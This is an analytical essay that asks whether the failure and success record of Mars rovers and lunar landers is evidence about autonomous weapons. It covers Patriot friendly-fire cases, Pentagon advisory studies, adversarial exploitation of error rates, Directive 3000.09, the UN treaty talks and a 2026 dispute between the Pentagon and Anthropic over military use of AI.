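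Uncrewed wingmen, jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, have nobody on board to step in. The US Air Force's first two designs, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, made their maiden flights in August and October 2025, with people supervising from the ground. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with a missile, in a trial that tested whether it and two crewed aircraft could share data and act on it. The crew of one of those aircraft authorised the shot, so a person still made the decision to fire, the same kind of decision that went wrong over Iraq and the Persian Gulf.

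None of these trials included an enemy trying to deceive the sensors or break the link. No perception or communication failures from the trials have become public, but that is only weak evidence that such failures would be rare in combat.

### What the public record leaves out

Armed forces publish much less about their failures than space agencies do, and often choose what to count. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army and the manufacturer of the Patriot missile system claimed success rates of up to 80% for it. Congress's auditors later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements, and too little data to judge the rest. NBC reports their finding less cautiously, as no more than four interceptions of 47 Scuds.

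The claims for 2003 hold up better, but they too depend on what is counted. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that Patriots intercepted all nine missiles they engaged, a count that leaves out the two aircraft. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, found 23 Iraqi launches in an earlier Army report and called the claim of a perfect record "a wild twisting of the facts", according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). Both missile counts can be correct, because Patriot units did not try to stop missiles heading for places they had no orders to defend.

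The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, as are the reports of the boards of inquiry. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its summary on the F/A-18, and it did not explain why the operators had mistaken a jet for a missile. Most of what the public knows about the order to make the launchers ready comes from Hawley, who described it almost 14 years after the shootdown.

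Secrecy can hide successes as well as failures, since a military may not want an enemy to know how well a weapon works. But mistakes that hurt nobody are especially likely to go unreported. The Navy declined to comment on its drone boat collision, and the public has seen it only because someone gave Reuters the videos. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot units came close to firing on friendly aircraft as early as 1991. Nobody has published how many such near misses there were.

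## Whether the space record carries over to military autonomy

Armed forces publish so little about their failures that the space record is a tempting substitute. It is public, it covers decades, and investigators have traced most of the accidents to a cause. Someone who distrusts autonomous weapons might argue from it like this:

1. Robots in remote places do poorly when people cannot support them.
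2. Weapons would face harder conditions than space robots do.
3. Machines that do poorly in easier conditions will do worse in harder ones.
4. Armed forces should therefore not let weapons act alone.

The claim about robots in remote places is too broad. Perseverance has steered itself for most of its distance on Mars, but people had to work out what was wrong with Spirit in 2004. The record also depends on what people allowed the robots to try. As long as AutoNav's settings kept it off slopes steeper than 16 degrees, nobody could learn from Mars whether it would have managed them.

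The argument also lacks the comparison with people that its conclusion requires. A weapon acting alone might often make mistakes, but a person in its position might make more or be unable to act at all. The word "alone" is also vague. It could describe a missile that steers itself for ten seconds towards a target chosen by a pilot, or a drone that spends a day looking for its own targets.

### Who uses the comparison, and for what

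In his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, MIT professor David Mindell uses the Mars rovers to argue against full autonomy, according to a review in The Space Review. He considers the rovers a success because they serve as extensions of the teams on Earth who plan their paths and tasks, and he recommends similar partnerships between people and machines for aircraft, submersibles and cars. He also finds it odd to complain that rovers are slow, since nothing in geology requires a quick response.

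A rover team can spend a day planning its next move because the rock will still be there, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The rovers are good evidence that people and machines can work together across a long delay, but only in cases where the delay does no harm.

A more general argument comes from the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a dot on a radar screen is a missile. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much, such as how many missed missiles would be as bad as one airliner shot down. They expect machines to do well when data are plentiful and people can state their judgment in advance. The last column of this table extends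 their scheme to Perseverance:

| Data | Judgment | Who should do it | Military example | Rover example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Easy to define | Machine | Logistics | Steering between boulders |
| Sparse | Easy to define | Machine, at some risk | Targeting errors | Crossing featureless ground |
| Plentiful | Difficult | Both together | Intelligence and planning | Choosing a rock to core |
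| Sparse | Difficult | People | Strategy and command | Grinding a rock that may roll |

The scheme fits the rovers fairly well, which suggests that the same two questions are useful in both settings. But the answers can differ, so the rovers' results are not a forecast for weapons. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that war may lack both good data and clear judgment, so armed forces will need people more as they use more AI. Lindsay told Georgia Tech that the conditions that make AI work in business are the hardest to meet in a military environment.

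In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay points out that AI needs many opportunities for training, while wars are rare and unpredictable. The war in Ukraine has weakened that point. An army that launches thousands of drones a month can collect a great deal of footage, though the enemy's vehicles and defences may look different by the time software trained on it is ready. Lindsay's wider warning that success in commerce is a poor guide to success in war applies equally to success in space. AutoNav's results on Mars, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

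### The Pentagon's advisers

The Defense Science Board, the advisory panel that reported on Patriot in 2005, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* in 2012. The panel concluded that the armed forces were making too little use of functions that already worked, such as automatic landing, route planning and returning to base when the radio link fails. It blamed poor design, operators' lack of trust and the services' haste in sending new systems to war.

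The panel also called many existing designs brittle because engineers had tuned them for situations they understood, which made them more likely to fail in others. It warned that most experience with uncrewed systems came from places where nobody challenged American control of the air, and that the systems had hardly been tested against jamming, cyber-attacks or enemy fire. The panel therefore accepted much of the claim about harder conditions, but it still wanted more autonomy, and it recommended better tests and exercises that include an enemy's likely methods.

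The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) urged the Pentagon to move faster on autonomy and listed the conditions in which it is most valuable, including unreliable communications, danger, long missions and decisions that people cannot make quickly enough. People who argue from the space record cite largely the same conditions as reasons to keep humans in charge. Harsh conditions make a machine more likely to fail, but they also make it harder for a person to do the job instead, so they are not enough to decide whether humans should stay in charge.

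The 2016 study called for people or machines to be able to tell, during a mission, whether a system was still working within its "envelope of competence". Schiaparelli and the first ispace lander would not have met that requirement, because neither could detect that its estimate was wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* points out that the study did not examine catastrophic failures in any depth. In 2017, CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, listed an "underappreciation of the fundamental unpredictability of autonomous systems" among the problems it found at the Pentagon.

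### A pilot who wanted warplanes to copy the rovers

In *Autonomous Warplanes*, Schroer (2016) used the rovers to argue for military autonomy and recommended that the US Air Force follow NASA's example. Schroer, a major in the Air National Guard, flew Predator drones by satellite link, which delayed his commands by several seconds. All the traffic passed through a few ground stations, so one thunderstorm or attack could disable a large part of the fleet. NASA, which had a much longer delay and much less bandwidth, had responded by letting its rovers make more decisions.

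Schroer wanted the Air Force to build autonomy in separate modules and test each one thoroughly. He also recommended "adjustable autonomy", in which the machine does what it can and refers problems it can't solve to a person. New functions would first advise the pilot. For example, a Predator's crew usually sees the ground through a narrow telescopic view, so software could use the nose camera to warn them of clouds. The functions would act independently only after the crew had come to trust them. JPL introduced the On-Board Planner in much the same way, giving it one power at a time.

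His evidence that autonomy made the rovers so productive is weaker. He credits the rovers' increasing distances to OASIS, the research software that AEGIS grew out of, and compares the 35.76 kilometres Opportunity had driven by then with Spirit's 7.7. But the two rovers were nearly identical, and both rarely used AutoNav. Opportunity got farther largely because it had easier ground and kept driving for years after Spirit got stuck.

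At the accuracy Schroer quotes, errors would also do more harm in military use than in space. OASIS found 85% of the dust devils near the rover and identified rocks with more than 90% accuracy. If it misses a dust devil, scientists lose a picture. Schroer suggests using a similar detector to point out civilians near a target. If it detected each person 90% of the time and its misses were independent, it would miss at least one of five bystanders in 41% of cases. It could still save lives by pointing out people the crew had missed, but a crew that relied on it might look less carefully.

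The space record carries over most directly to military spacecraft, which face the same radiation and also go without repair. In *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, Jones, Stafford and colleagues brought together NASA, the Department of the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The agencies have different missions but share needs such as reliability and the ability to adapt to anomalies. Jones and colleagues recommended that the agencies record and share anomalies more fully, because obstacles to sharing were holding back software that could detect and diagnose faults.

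### Delayed links, jammed links and safe states

A radio signal to Mars is slow but dependable. Mission teams know years ahead when the Sun will interrupt it, and they plan for those dates. An enemy with a jammer can choose when to interrupt a weapon's link and may also send false signals, so the weapon can lose contact when it needs help.

Jamming supports the claim that weapons face harder conditions than spacecraft, but it undermines the advice to leave decisions to people, who may be unable to reach the weapon. Designers can program a weapon that loses its link to return home, continue towards a target a person has already chosen, or select its own target. Only the last option requires the machine to decide whom to attack, so jamming is a much better argument for autonomous navigation than for autonomous targeting.

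A rover that meets something unexpected can usually stop. For a weapon, the nearest equivalent is to hold fire, and whether that is safe depends on the weapon's job. An attack drone can often turn back or crash in an empty field. Its owner loses the chance to strike and, if it crashes, the drone. An air-defence battery that holds fire may let a missile through, as the battery at Dhahran did in 1991.

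The lack of a safe state therefore strengthens the argument against autonomy most for defensive weapons, but those weapons also leave people the least time to do better than the machine. Lunar landers are a closer comparison to a missile in flight than rovers are, because neither a lander nor a missile can stop and wait. Only five of the 12 landers that attempted a lunar landing between 2019 and 2025 ended upright. The comparison is unfair to missiles, though, because most of those landers were their operators' first or second attempt, while an army can test the same type of missile many times.

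### Cheap machines and faster chips

NASA has only one Perseverance, whereas an army with thousands of cheap drones can lose most of them and still gain from using them. If each drone has a 30% chance of hitting its target, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five sent at the same target will hit, provided they fail independently. The manufacturer can also learn from the misses and change the software within weeks. Rover teams' caution is therefore poor evidence of how much an army could sensibly delegate.

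Launching more drones produces more mistakes as well as more hits. If one launch in 200 struck the wrong target, 10,000 launches would produce about 50 wrong strikes. Drones that run the same software also share its weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool all five, in which case the 83% would be far too high.

Faster computers also weaken the argument. A drone can carry a modern chip that runs image-recognition software much too demanding for Perseverance's main processor. But many of the failures in space had little to do with computing speed. With a faster processor, Schiaparelli would still have calculated the wrong altitude, because it would have combined a correct distance with a false tilt. Nor could a faster processor have helped Perseverance's planners determine how loose the soil was on Summerland Trail.

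Wear matters less for military systems than for spacecraft. A drone that flies for half an hour has little time to break down, and people can service most military equipment between missions. Uncrewed ships on long voyages are the main exception, and experience with rovers and underwater gliders is directly useful for them.

### An opponent who looks for errors

An enemy can find out what confuses a weapon and deliberately expose the weapon to more of it. This is the strongest reason to think that a machine's record in space overstates how well it would do in war. Perseverance met featureless ground at Lookout Hill because its route led there, and no one was trying to confuse the rover.

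The computer scientist David Parnas made a similar case in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* sets out his reasons. The software would have to assume how enemy missiles and decoys behaved, but the enemy could change some of that behavior on the day of battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use. Programmers had sometimes flown to ships by helicopter to correct military software, but there would be no time for that in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

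Parnas's argument applies best to a system that has to work the first time, in a battle nobody has rehearsed. It is weaker for drones that fly every day, because their makers can respond to each new trick the enemy tries. His argument also did not rule out missile defence on a smaller scale, as Patriot's nine interceptions in 2003 show. But he was right that testers can try only the tricks they think of.

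Perseverance's failures show why a low average error rate is so little comfort against an opponent. An average depends on how often the machine fails in each kind of situation and on how often it meets that kind:

average failure rate = sum of (share of each situation × failure rate in that situation)

Engineers can measure the failure rates, but in war the opponent influences the shares. Perseverance's visual odometry failed at about 40% of attempts on the bland ground near Lookout Hill and about 0.1% elsewhere. Without any change to the software, the average would depend on how much of the route was bland:

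| Share of driving on bland ground | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.18% (actual) | 0.17% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 40% |

An opponent who could, half the time, put the rover on ground it handles badly would make its average performance more than a hundred times worse. For the same reason, thousands of successful tests put an upper bound on the failure rate only for the mix of situations tested.

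The opponent first has to find the weakness. If it shows up in one encounter in 500, an opponent who watches 1,000 encounters has an 86% chance of seeing it at least once. They still have to recognise it and reproduce it, which may be difficult or impossible. But a side that faces thousands of drones gets many chances to do so, and can also take captured drones apart and test them.

An enemy can exploit people's weaknesses too. Armies have used dummy tanks to fool human pilots since the Second World War. But a trick that fools one pilot may not fool the next, and pilots warn each other, whereas every copy of a program makes the same mistake until someone changes the program. Average performance also hides how unevenly a system performs across settings. In the Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre warns that AI systems can outperform people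 in some settings and fail catastrophically in others.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to go beyond decoys. If AI becomes good at solving one problem, they write, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". An enemy might corrupt the data a system learns from, or exploit its mistakes to divide allies and turn the public against a war. A weapon that kills bystanders because someone deceived it could harm its owner more than one that misses.

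### Harm to the machine and harm to others

NASA may lose a rover that makes a mistake, but an autonomous weapon that makes one may kill people who had no part in the decision to use it. A space agency can weigh a rover's extra science against the risk of losing it, because the agency gets the science and bears the loss. An army that accepts a higher error rate to save time or protect its own soldiers may pass the risk on to civilians.

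This difference supports the advice not to let weapons act alone, but it does not come from the space record. The belief that a machine should never decide to kill does not depend on how reliably landers work. Someone who mainly wants fewer deaths would have to compare machines with people, as Schroer does when he writes that the standard should be human performance, not perfection. He concedes that it is unclear whether the commander, the engineer, the programmer or someone else would answer for a wrongful death.

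Putting a person in charge does not by itself prevent mistakes. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI do not lie in the technology. AI changes how people work, and they may hand over more of their thinking than they intended. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the authority to overrule the computer but had been trained to trust it. The rover teams are a better model of supervision because they have time to study the data, can simulate the next step, and can wait until they understand the problem. An air-defence crew usually cannot do any of these things.

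### What governments require

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The original version bans no lethal autonomous weapon but requires "a much more rigorous review and approval process", according to a Defense Science Board summary quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016). Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before it is developed and again before it is used in the field. Some defensive weapons that work under human supervision are exempt from this review, such as those that protect ships and bases from very fast attacks.

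The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operators intended must break it off or request further instructions. AutoNav follows a similar rule when it finds no safe path, a condition that a rover can easily detect. A weapon that has misidentified its target may not detect the error, and so may not request instructions.

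International talks have moved slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on these weapons by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations in New York. The Geneva group has a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement. It was scheduled to meet twice in 2026, in March and from the end of August, before a conference to review the convention in November.

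Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, and that users cannot predict well enough whom these weapons will strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people. It proposes limits on what other autonomous weapons can target, and on where and for how long they can operate. The United States and Russia have argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient, and American delegates have added that greater precision could spare civilians.

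The space record offers some support for the Red Cross's limits on place and time. Rover drivers set similar limits, using waypoints and keep-out zones for each drive, because software is most dependable in conditions like those it was tested in. Such limits would work less well against an enemy who can change the conditions inside the permitted area.

### The dispute over AI models

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over how the armed forces may use AI models such as Anthropic's Claude, which had just planned two of the Perseverance rover's drives. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

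Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might be vital to national defence, but that today's AI models were too unreliable to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in using AI in either of these ways, but that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

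OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but its published terms bar the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. How much this rules out depends on Directive 3000.09, which does not specify how much human judgment is required. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, so a weapon that had lost its radio link could not use them.

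Amodei objects that current models are not reliable enough, so better models and convincing tests could in principle remove his objection. The Pentagon's objection is about who has the right to decide, and it would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.
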